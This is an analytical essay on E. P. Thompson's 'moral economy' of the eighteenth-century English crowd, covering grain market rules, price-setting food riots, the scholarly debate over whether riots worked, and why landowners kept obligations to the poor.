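# The Moral Economy and the Decline of Elite Obligations to the Poor under Markets

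## What the moral economy was

The moral economy was a set of beliefs and practices among the poor of eighteenth-century England. They held that food should sell at a customary price in hard times, and that the powerful had a duty to ensure this. The historian E. P. Thompson popularized the idea in *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century* (1971), and argued that the free market in grain and the doctrine that justified it broke down these obligations. Scholars have since applied the phrase to Vietnamese peasants, Scottish coalfields and online file-sharing, so it needs a clear definition before anyone can ask why the rich kept such obligations and why they stopped.

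### Bread, magistrates and the grain trade

A labouring family of the period lived largely on bread. Charles Smith, a writer on the grain trade, estimated in the 1760s that 3.75 million of the roughly six million people in England and Wales ate wheat, and the rest ate rye, barley or oats. The share of a family's money that went on bread depended on the price. David Davies and Sir Frederick Eden collected household budgets in the high-priced years of the 1790s, and on average 53 per cent of spending went on bread and other flour-based food. Two economists who studied prices over a long period allow only 20 per cent. Thompson (1971) took the gap to mean that families kept eating the same amount of bread when its price rose and gave up other things. A Bristol pamphlet of 1758 describes the same pattern, in which a labourer spent half of each shilling on bread and half on coarse meat and vegetables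 in a normal year, but the whole shilling on bread when it was expensive.

A dearth was a time of scarce and very expensive food, less severe than a famine. Even a partial crop failure could cause one. The agricultural writer Arthur Young calculated in 1796 that the wheat crop had fallen short by less than a quarter, while the price had risen by 81 per cent.

Justices of the peace, unpaid magistrates who came mostly from the landowning gentry, had to cope with a dearth locally. They had no professional police. Soldiers might take two or three days to arrive, as the crowd knew, and a magistrate who sent for them had to go on living in the district after they left, where he might face threatening letters and broken windows.

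Much of this government worked by paternalism, rule or employment in which the powerful protect dependants in return for loyalty, labour or deference. Between individuals, this is a patron-client relationship, in which a powerful person gives protection and aid and a weaker one returns service and support. Hutchcroft (2017) stresses that such ties are personal, face-to-face and between people of unequal status. An English landowner could have such ties with the tenants on the estate, but mostly not with several hundred miners from another parish. Some of the later disagreement about the moral economy comes from people picturing one or the other of these cases.

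A customary price is one that a community regards as fair because of long usage, regardless of supply and demand. The subsistence norm is the rule that nobody's claim to profit or rent may push others below what they need to live. People who shared the norm could still disagree about the price. In Devon in 1756, a crowd announced that it would have corn at 4s. 9d. a bushel. Sir George Yonge, a local landowner, agreed with his neighbours to stay a little above that price, and sent his own corn to market for the poor at 5s. 3d. and 5s. 6d.

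All of this took place in a commercial society. By the 1720s many large farmers sold their grain to dealers by sample instead of carting it to the local market. Later in the century the millers of Hertfordshire and the Thames Valley ran large businesses, and towns outside the main corn districts could not have fed themselves without middlemen. The older model of a supervised local market had, in Thompson's words, "an ideal existence, and also a fragmentary real existence". The authorities forgot it in good years and revived it in bad ones. Both sides in the quarrel took markets for granted but disagreed about what the people in them owed each other.

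### Where the phrase came from

The term is older than Thompson, whom people often credit with coining it. Ukah (2022), in *Moral Economy*, reports that the historian Norbert Götz found the earliest known use in a Cambridge sermon of 1729, where it referred to the order that God intended for creation. The term had entered politics by 1837, when Bronterre O'Brien, a journalist in the Chartist movement for working men's votes, used it against the economists. He wrote that "there is a moral economy as well as political" and accused them of keeping it out of sight. He objected that they praised large capitals and the division of labour for making goods cheap but never mentioned what a lifetime at one fixed task did to the worker.

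The phrase reached modern historians through Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), which described food riots as drawing their legitimacy from an older moral economy that condemned profiteering on necessities, and the riots of 1795 as a last desperate effort to reimpose it. The anthropologist Didier Fassin observes in *Moral Economies Revisited* (2009) that Thompson used the term incidentally in that book, almost without conviction. While waiting for the book's proofs, Thompson began a study of British and French grain riots with Richard Cobb, a historian of France. The collaboration lapsed, and Thompson's share grew into the 1971 essay.

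Thompson's politics are relevant to how one reads his account of the moral economy. *EP Thompson's moral economy and legacy* (Kirk, 2025) recounts that he was a Marxist who left the Communist Party in 1956 and became a central figure in "history from below", the effort to write about ordinary people as agents with reasons of their own. Kirk, who studied at the research centre Thompson founded at Warwick, places the essays on moral economy within a Marxist tradition of criticism of capitalism. Thompson would probably have agreed, but the evidence in the essays still has to be judged separately from his politics.

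### Hunger and the decision to riot

The essay opens by attacking what Thompson called the "spasmodic" view of popular history, in which the common people appear only when a bad harvest or a slump in trade provokes them to act. He found this view in the work of respected historians. Max Beloff had written that attacks on corn dealers "must have degenerated into mere excuses for crime". T. S. Ashton had explained riots among coal miners as "the instinctive reaction of virility to hunger". The American economist W. W. Rostow had gone furthest, with a "social tension chart" of 1948 that combined unemployment and food prices to plot unrest over time.

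Thompson accepted that hungry people protest, but he objected to ending the explanation there. He wrote that one could as well draw up a "sexual tension chart" and discover that sexual activity increases after puberty. For him, the interesting question was what people do when they are hungry, and how custom and reason shape their actions.

He claimed that almost every crowd action of the century had "some legitimizing notion" behind it. The men and women in the crowd believed that they were defending traditional rights or customs, and that the wider community supported them. They agreed on specific matters, such as how a farmer could properly sell, what a miller could take, and what a dealer could not do. Violations of these shared assumptions, as much as actual want, usually prompted direct action.

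The conduct of the crowds gives this some support. One standard history describes Cornish tin miners plundering granaries at Falmouth in 1727. But the local magistrates, who had no sympathy with the miners, reported that most of those who carried off corn gave it away or sold it at a quarter of the price, which does not fit the description of plunder. Direct testimony is scarcer, but Walter Stephens, indicted for riot in Gloucestershire in 1766, allegedly declared that what the mob had done "was right and justifiable".

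Twenty years later, in *Customs in Common*, Thompson (1991) added a comparative argument that seems stronger than anything in the original essay. The worst famines did not produce the most rioting, as they should have if hunger caused riots. In north-west England in the 1590s and 1620s, people apparently died of famine without disturbing the peace. Ireland had a few riots against food exports early in the famine of 1845–47, and then so few that the Queen's speech of 1847 could commend the Irish for their "patience and resignation". In Bengal in 1943–44, a medical officer saw people die in the street in front of shops full of grain. Thompson concluded that the groups who riot are those who "sense that they have a little power to help themselves", while there is still food in the barns to bargain over. On this account, the crowd's moral claim and its power to press it tended to appear together,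 so it is hard to say what the claim could have achieved alone.

The claim that hunger alone does not explain riots now looks secure, but Thompson's claim of a consensus is less certain. Grain exporters plainly did not share it, and Thompson conceded that one cannot say which groups endorsed the crowd's theories at any given moment. He also conceded that "duties", "obligations" and "reciprocity" are mostly historians' words, and that rioters were more likely to call a dealer a rogue. The historian John Stevenson complained that the essay did not explain why some places rioted repeatedly while others stayed quiet; Thompson replied that this had not been his subject. John Bohstedt, after studying riots from 1550 to 1850, judged the concept too broad for the variety of local cases. In Kirk's summary of his argument, motives and targets changed over time. It is probably safest to establish place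 by place whether a consensus existed.

### Narrow and wide meanings

By 1991 other scholars had used the term in so many ways that Thompson felt obliged to explain what he had meant by it. He wrote that his own usage had in general been confined to "confrontations in the market-place over access ...", above all food. It covered the beliefs and practices surrounding the marketing of food during shortages, the claims that crowds made on the authorities, and the anger that profiteering provoked when lives were at risk. He argued that values counted as a moral economy only if they belonged to a particular balance of social forces, since otherwise historians would find moral economies everywhere.

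With this narrow definition, historians know what to look for and roughly when it disappeared. But the definition excludes wages, rents and poor relief, where rich and poor also had claims on each other. Thompson himself was unsure that it should be so narrow. Adrian Randall had shown that the Gloucestershire weaving communities that rioted over food in 1766 had made the same appeals to custom and old statutes in an industrial dispute in 1756, and Thompson said he was "more than half persuaded" that this was a moral economy as well.

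In a private communication to Thompson, the sociologist Charles Tilly suggested that the term "moral economy" makes sense when people can claim a commodity by some right other than money, and third parties will act to support the claim. Membership of the community might, for example, count for more than ability to pay. This test is attractive because one can check whether a case meets it. A hungry man at a farmhouse door meets it if a magistrate or the neighbours will make the farmer sell to him at a price he can afford, but not if he can only beg. But Tilly's wording does not require dearth, custom or a crowd, so a state pension or free hospital treatment might also pass, and Thompson's subject would then extend well beyond the market-place.

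Paul Greenough, a historian of the Bengal famine, used the term even more broadly, for relations of exchange in which the welfare and merit of both parties come before the profit of either. Thompson allowed that such a broad definition was useful if it led historians to exchanges that orthodox economics had overlooked. But the definition has no clear limits, and it leaves out enforcement. Greenough's Bengali evidence raises another difficulty, because people in crisis there asked for "boons", "help" and "gifts" and seldom spoke of rights. He argued that household heads and patrons abandoned the dependants they considered least essential during the famine. Thompson thought the evidence for abandonment within families was thin. Even so, a gift offers weaker protection than a right that others will enforce, because the giver can withhold it.

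In peasant studies the meaning shifted again. The political scientist James C. Scott moved attention from the price of bread to access to land and to what landlords owed tenants in a bad year. Michael Watts, writing on the Hausa of northern Nigeria, saw no benevolence in such arrangements. "The moral economy was not especially moral", he wrote, and rulers paid for it because it preserved a system from which they profited. Such work shows well what the powerful got in return, but it largely leaves out the bargaining between crowd and magistrate that was central to the English case.

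Looser uses of the term have since multiplied. Fassin lists studies of the moral economy of embryonic stem cells and of the Victorian aquarium, and complains that commentators conflate a system for exchanging goods with a system of norms. Palomera and Vetta (2016), in *Moral Economy*, raise the related problem that scholars who study values for their own sake tend to neglect who produces resources and who receives them. Götz (2015), in *'Moral economy'*, by contrast, objects to reserving the term for a traditional consensus that market forces swept away, and thinks it could help explain modern civil society.

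From here on, "moral economy" means shared beliefs and practices about what people owe one another in economic life. In discussions of the eighteenth-century crowd, it has Thompson's narrower meaning of access to food in times of dearth. Comparing corn markets with, say, Highland estates requires the wider sense. Its looseness is a drawback, but Tilly's question about who will back the claim is a useful check on it.

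### Conscience, interest and threat

John Toogood, a substantial farmer at Sherborne in Dorset, left his sons an account of the spring of 1757. Prices were high and there was "general complaint", but Sherborne had never had a riot. On 30 April a crowd rioted in the market house and carried off flour from a nearby mill. The next Monday someone found an anonymous letter warning Toogood's brother to bring his wheat to market at a reasonable price or lose his barns. He had just sold wheat to a miller at 14s. 10d. a bushel. The leading inhabitants met, surveyed the neediest families and raised about £100. They bought wheat at 10s. and 12s. a bushel and promised to sell it to the poor at 8s. until harvest. In the same notice, they warned that anyone who rioted or used threats would be imprisoned. At the end of his account, Toogood advised his sons never to be foremost in raising the price of corn,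 and to show "some Compassion and Charity" to the poor.

The elite could keep their duties to the poor from conscience, from interest or under threat. A person acts from conscience if he would keep the duty even with nothing to gain or fear. He acts from interest if he expects something he values in return, such as labourers fit for the harvest, loyal tenants or a good name in the county. He acts under threat if he fears what the poor will do otherwise. Interest and threat are both self-regarding, but the distinction matters because people whose labour nobody wants may still be able to threaten the elite, for example by burning barns.

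At Sherborne, the timing suggests that the money was a response to threat. Nobody raised a subscription when the complaints began, but money came within days of the riot and the letter. Thompson (1971) thought this typical, and remarked that a riot in the next parish did more to encourage charity than the sight of the poor on their knees in church. Yet Toogood may have meant his advice sincerely. He also farmed among these people and would have to go on doing so. Any of the three motives would have led him to recommend cheap wheat.

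Such cases cannot show which motive mattered most, because the rich still needed the poor and still had reason to fear them. Cases in which the rich stopped needing the poor as workers or soldiers, while the memory of the obligation was still fresh, are more informative because they can show whether the norm lasts without the need.

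## How market rules and food riots kept bread affordable

In ordinary years, the duty to keep bread affordable took the form of rules about who could sell grain, where, when and to whom. Crowds remembered these rules after magistrates let them lapse, and when grain was scarce they rioted to enforce their own version. The evidence shows fairly clearly how the rules and riots worked, but much less clearly how far they made bread cheaper.

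### From the field to the loaf

In *The Moral Economy of the English Crowd in the Eighteenth Century*, Thompson pieced the rules together from statutes, common law and local custom. Farmers had to bring their corn (grain of any kind) to the local market in bulk. They could not sell it while it stood in the field, or hold it back in the hope of a higher price. They also could not sell by sample, showing a dealer a handful and delivering the rest somewhere else. At the market, nobody could trade until a bell rang. The poor then had the first chance to buy, in small quantities, while officials watched the weights and measures. Once the poor had what they needed, a second bell rang and licensed dealers could buy.

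Bans on three trading practices reinforced this timetable. Forestalling was buying goods before they reached the market, regrating was buying them to resell in the same market or a nearby one, and engrossing was buying up stocks to raise the price. Parliament had codified the law under Edward VI in the mid-sixteenth century. A dealer who bought grain could not resell it at a profit in the same market within three months. Strict enforcement would have stopped most of the wholesale grain trade.

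Families who bought grain took it to a miller, then baked at home or paid to use a common oven. The miller kept a customary share of the flour as toll. The share stayed the same whatever the price, so the toll was worth more when flour was expensive. Customers complained of long delays and of getting back flour made from worse grain than they had brought.

In London and the larger towns, where most people bought their bread ready-made, magistrates set the Assize of Bread. They took the current price of wheat, added an allowance for the baker, and used the total to set either the price or the weight of a loaf. When wheat prices rose, the loaf cost more or shrank. The Assize therefore capped the baker's earnings but did not control the price of wheat, and it did not cover millers. It also allowed so little profit on the coarse "household" loaf that bakers made as few as they could, and made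 them badly.

Even so, Charles Smith, who argued for free trade in grain, wanted large towns to keep the Assize because it showed people that bakers charged no more than the magistrates thought reasonable. The Assize seems to have given bakers some protection. At Norwich in 1740, the crowd fixed a note to the door of every baker in the city, and it named a price for wheat instead of bread.

The size of the bushel mattered as much as its price. The standard Winchester bushel held eight gallons, but the Stamford bushel held sixteen and the Carlisle bushel twenty-four. In 1795 a writer in Hampshire reported that the local market had just changed from a nine-gallon bushel to the Winchester. He thought the poor were wrong to blame the change for high prices, but he also said that buyers were now paying as much for eight gallons as they had once paid for nine. That is a rise of an eighth per gallon,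 which would not show up in prices per bushel.

### Rules for bad years

A pamphleteer complained in 1718 that grass now grew in market-places where farmers had once brought hundreds of loads of corn. Some farmers, he wrote, still brought a single load to set a market price, but sold the rest by sample. At Chippenham in 1766, a gentleman sent an agent to buy a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) soon after the bell. Many loads were on show, but the agent heard that each was already sold. In 1772, a letter writer from Dorchester accused the large farmers of refusing to sell less than forty bushels at a time, which no labourer could afford. By 1795, according to David Davies, who collected household budgets, a farmer would sell a single bushel to a poor man only as a favour, and usually only to his own labourers. The poor had to turn to small shops, which charged more.

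The market rules decayed unevenly. In 1748 Manchester's market court fined William Wyat 20 shillings for selling before the bell and declaring that he would sell at any time of day he liked. In 1795 Preston still reserved the first hour of its market, from 8 to 9 a.m., for townspeople, and Exeter tried to keep small dealers out until noon.

Magistrates who revived the rules in a dearth had a precedent in the Book of Orders, emergency instructions that the Crown issued to magistrates during scarcities between about 1580 and 1630. Under the Elizabethan version, magistrates attended the market, and if too little grain arrived, they inspected farmers' barns and ordered them to bring in suitable quantities. They could also set a price. Under the 1630 version, they were to obtain low prices for the poor by "earnest" persuasion, with a warning that the king would fix prices if the owners of grain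 refused. The system deteriorated during the Civil Wars of the 1640s, but a publisher reprinted the Orders in 1758, a year of dearth.

In 1709, 1740, 1756 and 1766 the Privy Council, the Crown's executive body, posted proclamations against forestallers in an old type that few people could read. The proclamations helped magistrates frighten local dealers, but the government did not want to examine the law closely. When Surrey's magistrates asked in 1766 whether buying by sample was still an offence, they learned that the Secretary of State had no authority to interpret the laws. Prosecutions mostly reached small traders in butter, fish or potatoes. Manchester had for decades appointed three or four officers a year to prevent forestalling. In 1797, well after Parliament had repealed the statutes against it, the town appointed sixteen. J. S. Girdler, a Middlesex magistrate who campaigned against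 forestallers in 1796 and 1800, won convictions over profits of ten or fifteen shillings.

Thompson concluded that the authorities meant these prosecutions mainly as a signal to the poor that somebody was acting for them. This seems right for the eighteenth century, though twenty years later he gave the earlier Book of Orders more credit. The famines that struck the north-west in the 1590s and 1620s largely spared the south, and he thought the Orders, together with poor relief and charity, may have helped. The north-west had little corn and lacked the officials and money to carry out the Orders.

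The signal caused trouble for the people who sent it, because crowds enforced the law themselves. At Banbury and Chipping Norton in 1693, people pulled corn off the dealers' wagons and said they were putting the law in execution because the magistrates neglected it. In 1766 a dealer accused the justices of encouraging the idea that "the power and spirit of the mob is necessary to enforce the laws".

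### How a crowd set a price

In a price-setting riot, a crowd forces the sale of food at a price it thinks fair, often handing the money to the owner. Thompson regarded this as the characteristic action of the eighteenth century. His 1971 essay draws on reports from many counties, in which events follow a similar sequence.

Someone usually raised the crowd with a horn or a drum. At Stockton in 1740, a "Lady with a stick and a horn" did this. Women often began these actions because they did most of the buying, quickly noticed short weight, and thought the authorities were less likely to hurt them. At a colliery near Gateshead that same year, sixty or eighty miners stopped the winding gear at the start of the night shift and proposed going into Newcastle to settle the price of corn. Elsewhere people nailed notices to church doors. Someone at Kettering announced a football match with five hundred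 men a side as cover for an attack on a mill.

The crowd then took control of the food. At Handborough in Oxfordshire in 1795, people stopped a wagon of wheat and flour, and some women climbed up and threw the sacks onto the roadside. Members of the crowd offered the owner 40s. a sack for the flour and no more, and said they would take it by force if he refused. The owner answered, "If that must be the price, it must be the price." His consent mattered to both sides, because he got his money and the crowd became very difficult to prosecute.

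The crowd often tried to find an official to preside over the sale. The Handborough crowd made the parish constable take the money for fifteen sacks at 40s. each. Elsewhere people paid the owner directly. In 1766 the lace-workers of Honiton in Devon seized corn from farmers, sold it in the market at the popular price, and brought the farmers back the money and the empty sacks. A crowd at Oldham in 1800 limited each buyer to two pecks, or half a bushel.

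If food was still short, the crowd went out to the mills and farms, as magistrates had once done under the Book of Orders. The sheriff of Gloucestershire gave the fullest account in 1766. Weavers, labourers and apprentices toured the county in parties of fifty to a hundred, selling corn, bread, cheese and bacon at prices they set themselves. They generally gave the proceeds to the owners and, he reported, stole very little. When he lectured one large party on its misdemeanours, the men put down their cudgels, listened patiently, shouted "God Save the King", then picked up their cudgels and went on setting prices.

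Magistrates usually talked to food rioters, since soldiers might be days away. On 27 September 1766 Sir Richard Newdigate, an experienced Warwickshire justice, rode to Nuneaton and met the miners of Bedworth, who were carrying sticks. He promised to satisfy their reasonable demands if they threw the sticks away, and they did. He then went with them to the houses they suspected of hoarding, let five or six men in to search, and persuaded the owners to sell the cheese they found. The miners went home after Newdigate and two others each gave them half a guinea. The mayor of Penryn in Cornwall got worse terms in 1773, when three hundred tin miners made him agree to let them have corn for a third less than its owners had paid.

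Crowds treated owners more harshly if they refused to sell or provoked them. At Portsea in Hampshire in 1795, people paid the popular price in full to bakers and butchers who accepted it, but took goods from those who refused and left whatever money they chose. The worst violence at Newcastle in 1740, when miners and boatmen wrecked the Guildhall, came after merchants broke an agreement on prices and the authorities fired into the crowd.

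These are the orderly cases, and Thompson was using them to support an argument. Bohstedt's *The Politics of Provisions* (2010) records some eight hundred food riots in England over three centuries. They came in waves, and 131 of them, about a sixth of the total, took place in 1766 alone. Thompson ranks the waves of 1795 and 1800–1 above all the others. In the 1766 incidents, crowds forced traders to sell cheaply 39 times and seized goods 31 times. They did both in 14 incidents, which may or may not be included in those figures, so price-setting occurred in between 30 and 40 per cent of incidents. It was common, but it is a somewhat too tidy description of the typical food riot. In 46 incidents the crowd began by trying to enforce market rules, which fits Thompson's account well.

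Rioting was dangerous. In 1766 the country was at peace, and the Secretary at War had posted troops near likely trouble spots before the riots began. Soldiers shot about eight rioters dead that year, and the courts hanged another eight.

### The price in Devon

Bargaining in Devon in 1756 shows how the two sides arrived at a price. Rioters at Ottery had already seized farmers' corn, sold it at 5s. a bushel and attacked several mills. Sir George Yonge sent a servant to post a notice in the market-place that warned the rioters but also tried to conciliate them. The crowd insulted the servant, frightened the town crier and named a price of 4s. 9d. for the next market day, threepence lower than before.

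Yonge then rode into the town and told rich and poor that he would have to send for soldiers if things were not quiet. He also compromised, selling his own corn at 5s. 3d. and 5s. 6d., which was 11 to 16 per cent above the crowd's price. The poor got a price close to their own, and Yonge and his neighbours could say that they had not taken orders. The mayor of Exeter wrote back that the city had settled on 5s. 6d. and that everything went quiet as soon as the farmers lowered the price.

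Landowners could make such an offer partly because they had power over the people who grew the grain. In the same year a Shropshire magistrate heard that miners were threatening to thresh the farmers' corn for themselves, and he ordered each of his tenants to take some to the next market. In 1801 gentlemen near Exeter told tenants that they would lose their leases if they did not bring corn in. When the Exeter crowd demanded wheat at 10s. a bushel that year, the gentlemen and farmers met and refused any figure the crowd named, because they held that nobody should fix a price. The farmers then agreed to sell at 12s., with a share for every family according to its size. Opposition to fixing prices had hardened since 1756, but the two sides still settled on a figure somewhat above the crowd's.

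### What Sherborne paid for quiet

At Sherborne in 1757 the leading inhabitants left the market price alone and subsidised wheat for a list of the poorest families. They bought wheat at 10 and 12 shillings a bushel and sold these families about 60 bushels a week at 8 shillings, losing 2 to 4 shillings on each bushel.

| | Wheat bought at 10s. | Wheat bought at 12s. |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy per bushel | 2s. | 4s. |
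| Subsidy per week, on 60 bushels | £6 | £12 |
| Weeks that £100 would last | about 17 | about 8 |
| Seller's price compared with 14s. 10d. | 4s. 10d. less | 2s. 10d. less |

The scheme ran for about fourteen weeks, from the second week of May to the middle of August, which gives a total cost of £84 to £168. Thompson put it at £100 to £200. The original subscription of about £100 might just have covered the scheme if most of the wheat cost 10s. Otherwise, somebody had to find more.

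The last row of the table compares the contract prices with the 14s. 10d. that a miller had just paid the brother of John Toogood, the farmer who recorded the scheme. A family on the list paid 6s. 10d. a bushel less than the miller, a saving of 46 per cent. The subscribers covered only part of that saving, and the farmers who sold to the town at 10s. or 12s. covered the rest by accepting less than the miller's price. Toogood called the 14s. 10d. "a great price indeed", so the farmers may not normally have been able to get that much. But the letter threatening his brother's barns had presumably made a lower offer more attractive.

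If a person ate roughly eight bushels of wheat a year, 60 bushels a week would feed nearly 400 people and cost the subscribers about fourpence to sevenpence per person each week. In return, the town had peace until harvest. The subscribers were probably also protecting their barns and mills, any one of which could have cost more to replace than the whole scheme.

The arrangement did nothing for people who were not on the list. Men from neighbouring parishes came to Sherborne market with empty bags, and Toogood was pleased to report that they went home disappointed. Such subsidies could also make matters worse for people off the list, because the town's bidding for grain could raise the market price they still had to pay. In 1801, protesters at Exmouth asked for whatever stock there was at a price they could afford, and said they would refuse any subscription from the gentry "because it enhances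 the Price".

### Whether riots worked

Thompson admitted that the evidence on whether riots lowered prices was mixed. Prices fell after riots in some places and rose in others, and sometimes they moved in much the same way in markets with and without riots. He thought riots were probably self-defeating in the short run. Frightened farmers sometimes stayed away from market for weeks, and crowds that stopped grain from leaving their own district made the shortage worse in the next one.

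He argued that riots worked because people acted to avoid them. He compared riot to war, in which fighting seldom benefits either side but a credible threat of it can gain a lot. If farmers, dealers and magistrates everywhere expected trouble when prices went too high, that expectation held prices down even in towns that never rioted. Comparing riotous towns with quiet ones would then miss most of the effect, since both lived under the same threat. Official figures could also mislead, because the recorded market price might rise after a riot while the poor were buying subsidised grain that the figures did not include.

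This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, because almost any movement in prices would be compatible with it. Relief is a better place to look for evidence. In 1766 wealthy people in Northampton, King's Lynn and Buckingham raised subscriptions although their towns had no riots. At Ipswich the subscribers made relief conditional on good behaviour and said it would stop if rioting began. Ipswich fits Thompson's argument very well. Northampton fits it too, but ordinary charity in a hard year could also explain the subscription there.

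Dale Williams, who had written a doctoral thesis on the riots of 1766, attacked Thompson's essay in 1984 for paying too little attention to "the systems which produce wealth". He pointed out that the rioters of 1766 were themselves part of a highly developed capitalist market. Andrew Charlesworth and Adrian Randall replied in 1987 that Williams contradicted himself. Thompson added that Williams's own thesis weakened his case, since it described how clothing workers in the west of England stopped grain exports, regulated markets with unusual discipline, pushed farmers into supplying them and prompted local relief. Thompson was not neutral, since he was defending his own essay. Still, Williams's point about capitalism seems to do little to weaken Thompson's argument, because people who live by selling their labour and buying their bread can hold strong views about how others should sell it,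 and have more reason than most to do so.

Roger Wells, who wrote the most detailed study of the dearths of the 1790s, raised the more serious objection that the moral economy was in practice "a recipe for disaster". Riots kept farmers away from market, empty markets set off more riots, and crowds who blockaded roads and rivers held up food that larger towns depended on. A riot that helped a village in the corn country might therefore have starved Birmingham. Thompson conceded some of this, above all for the summer of 1795, when widespread blockades could have brought disaster to Birmingham, Nottingham and Leicester, but he observed that they did not. The objection still has force, because a remedy that works for one town can fail if every town uses it.

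Wells was less convincing on price controls. He wrote that "havoc" followed where the Assize of Bread operated, but his only evidence was an anecdote from Oxfordshire in 1800. Wendy Thwaites studied the Assize in Oxford carefully and found that it may have raised bread prices slightly in normal years and restrained them in years of dearth. Customers there were in effect paying a small premium for insurance, a reasonable bargain for families with no savings.

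The case of Pickard, Birmingham's largest merchant miller, is harder to classify. The crowd's hostility forced him out of business in September 1800, the sort of damage that worried Wells. But a company of "benevolent gentlemen" rented the mill and kept it running. They bought a large cargo of Baltic wheat, and the price rose so far that they made an embarrassing profit while selling flour to the poor below the usual rate. They feared what the public would say about their accounts, so they renewed the lease to reduce their gains. The price then fell, and they lost their profits and all their capital.

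Douglas Hay estimated that in a hard year perhaps 20 per cent of the English population could not have bought enough bread without help, even if they had spent money on nothing else, and that in a very hard year the figure could reach 45 per cent. A few pence on the bushel therefore mattered a great deal to these people. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield, who studied burials and other records from 404 parishes, found death rates 30 to 40 per cent above trend in 1727–9 and 1741–2, both periods of dearth and riot. In 1766–7 the rate was about 10 per cent above trend. The riot years of 1709, 1757 and 1795 are not among the years of high mortality.

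Thompson suggested that riots, by stimulating relief, may have helped to keep dearth from turning into famine. The figures are consistent with this but do not prove it, since epidemics may have caused many of the deaths and the later dearths may have been milder. Wrigley and Schofield also found that local mortality crises were most frequent in the south-west, from Gloucestershire down to Devon, which was one of the main areas for food riots. This suggests that the rioters had good reason to be afraid, but it does not show how many more people would have died without the riots.

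The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that riots made the authorities act. John Walter and Keith Wrightson concluded that seventeenth-century riots were "invariably successful in stimulating authoritative actions to alleviate grievances". "Invariably" may be too strong, but most eighteenth-century cases point the same way. Bohstedt attributes the riots more to need and practical politics than to attachment to old market customs, but he also thinks they worked, and describes them as in a sense a first draft of the welfare state. The claim gains some support from this agreement about the result among historians who disagree about the rioters' motives.

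### Who could bargain this way

Bohstedt's earlier book, on the years 1790 to 1810, has a chapter on Devon that Thompson considered the most persuasive analysis of the crowd's success. Bohstedt found that riots worked best in small and medium-sized market towns, and attributed this to local relationships. The rioters knew one another as neighbours and workmates, so they could act together and keep order among themselves. They also knew the magistrates, farmers and gentry, and would go on dealing with them after the crisis. Both sides remembered earlier riots and understood how far each could go. The crowd did not challenge property in general, and the authorities sometimes accepted a lower price if it avoided violence. In larger towns such as Manchester, dealers bought grain in distant markets and farmers seldom appeared, so a crowd had nobody nearby who could agree to its demands.

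Bohstedt argued that rioters must have gained something, since people would not otherwise have rioted so often or in such good order. This is suggestive, but people sometimes repeat things that fail, particularly when they have few alternatives. *Food riots and the politics of provisions in world history* (2014), also by Bohstedt, is more explicit about the conditions for a riot. Besides hunger and outrage, rioters needed enough solidarity to act together and enough confidence that the food they gained would outweigh the risk of punishment.

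These conditions help to explain who took part. Miners, weavers and tin workers, who lived and worked in large groups, took part repeatedly. Farm labourers were less active, although they were among the poorest people in the country. Many of those on yearly contracts could buy cheap grain from their employer, who could also identify and punish them. In East Anglia in 1795, travelling gangs of drainage workers started the trouble, and one observer noted that strangers were harder to quiet than local people. At Haverfordwest in Wales that year, the miners said the town's poor had asked them to come because they had not felt able to set the price by themselves.

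The same conditions fit Thompson's observation that famine victims rarely rioted. In the Bengal famine of 1873–4, more than 400,000 people settled along the roads where the government was giving out relief work. At first the women and children screamed and begged. Later, observers found thousands of people sitting silently on the ground in rows. Thompson suggested that starving people lack the strength to riot, that they have nothing to seize where no food is left, and that a riot risks offending the only people who might still help. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the number of riots as a measure of suffering, or quiet as a sign of contentment.

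People in Ireland also rioted over food, but they gained less from it. In the famine of 1740–1 crowds broke into bakers' shops in Dublin, boarded a ship on the Liffey and stopped a boat loaded with oats at Carrick-on-Suir, where troops fired on them. In 1758 the preacher John Wesley watched a crowd at Sligo unload a Dutch ship full of corn and sell it for the owners at the common price, calmly and without hurting anyone. Crowds in Devon used the same method. But Ireland had no poor law through which a riot could prompt relief, and fewer resident gentry whose standing depended on local peace. Thompson offered this as a speculative explanation for why the habit of rioting weakened there.

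He then proposed, partly as a joke, that rich countries could best help hungry ones by sending them experts in promoting riots. Thwaites, who read the chapter in manuscript, objected that governments had become much better armed. She cited an Oxfam description of an anti-riot vehicle with nineteen weapon points and bodywork that the crew could electrify to 7,000 volts. She pointed out that riots work only where something limits how harshly the authorities will repress them. Yonge and Newdigate could have sent for soldiers, but they chose to negotiate first.

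## Why the rich kept their obligations to the poor

Yonge and Newdigate presumably negotiated because they thought it was in their interest or because they thought it was right. A landowner who sold cheap corn in a dearth might have been protecting his barns, his labourers, his political following, his reputation or his soul. The corn cost him the same whatever his reason. It helps to consider what a landowner would have done if each of these had been his only reason.

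### Five ties

A tie here means a reason for a patron to pay. For each of five ties, the table gives the behaviour one would expect if only that tie remained.

| Tie | Whom the patron still helps | What makes him stop |
|---|---|---|
| Need for labour | Workers he will want at the next harvest | He can hire others, or do without them |
| Fear of disorder | People near his property who can act together | Soldiers, police or distance protect him more cheaply |
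| Need for soldiers or political support | Men who can fight, vote or fill a street for him | He no longer competes for power, or finds support elsewhere |
| Reputation among neighbours | Anyone whose distress the neighbours can see | His equals stop giving, or he moves away |
| Religious or personal conscience | The neediest, including the old, the sick and strangers | His beliefs change, or his heirs do not share them |

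An employer who cared only about labour would feed a ploughman through the winter but not feed his widow. A landowner who cared only about preventing disorder might feed the widow, since women so often began food riots, but he would do more for the miners at a colliery than for poorer farm labourers who were scattered. Some farmers sold cheap grain to their own yearly servants, which fits the need for labour, while relief at Ipswich was to stop if rioting began, which fits the fear of disorder.

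Popular support mattered in politics even though few men could vote. The duke of Newcastle, who spent decades in high office, said late in life that he loved a mob and had once headed one, and that the Hanoverian kings owed their throne to a mob. Thompson found that under the first two Georges many small Tory landowners sided with crowds, because both hated the courtiers and financiers who lived off the land tax. This alliance faded in the 1750s, as Tories recovered their places among the magistrates. Yet magistrates of both parties came to treat crowds gently as a matter of course, which suggests that the need for allies was not the main reason for doing so.

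Reputation depends on what other people do. If each landowner gives to the poor because his neighbours would otherwise think badly of him, all of them can stop at about the same time without damaging their reputations. One would expect such obligations to seem stable for years and then collapse quickly.

The Church officially encouraged the rich to follow their conscience. In its set homily for Rogation week, when parishioners walked the boundaries of the parish, it urged farmers to leave some ears of corn for the gleaners, the poor who gathered what the harvesters dropped. It also warned that God would destroy the house of the proud man. A farmer who obeyed because he feared God's punishment is hard to classify, but he belongs with the men of conscience because his reason did not depend on anything the poor could do for him or to him. Thompson doubted that the Church had much hold over relations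 between rich and poor by this time, since so many of its clergy were cousins of the gentry and sat beside them as magistrates.

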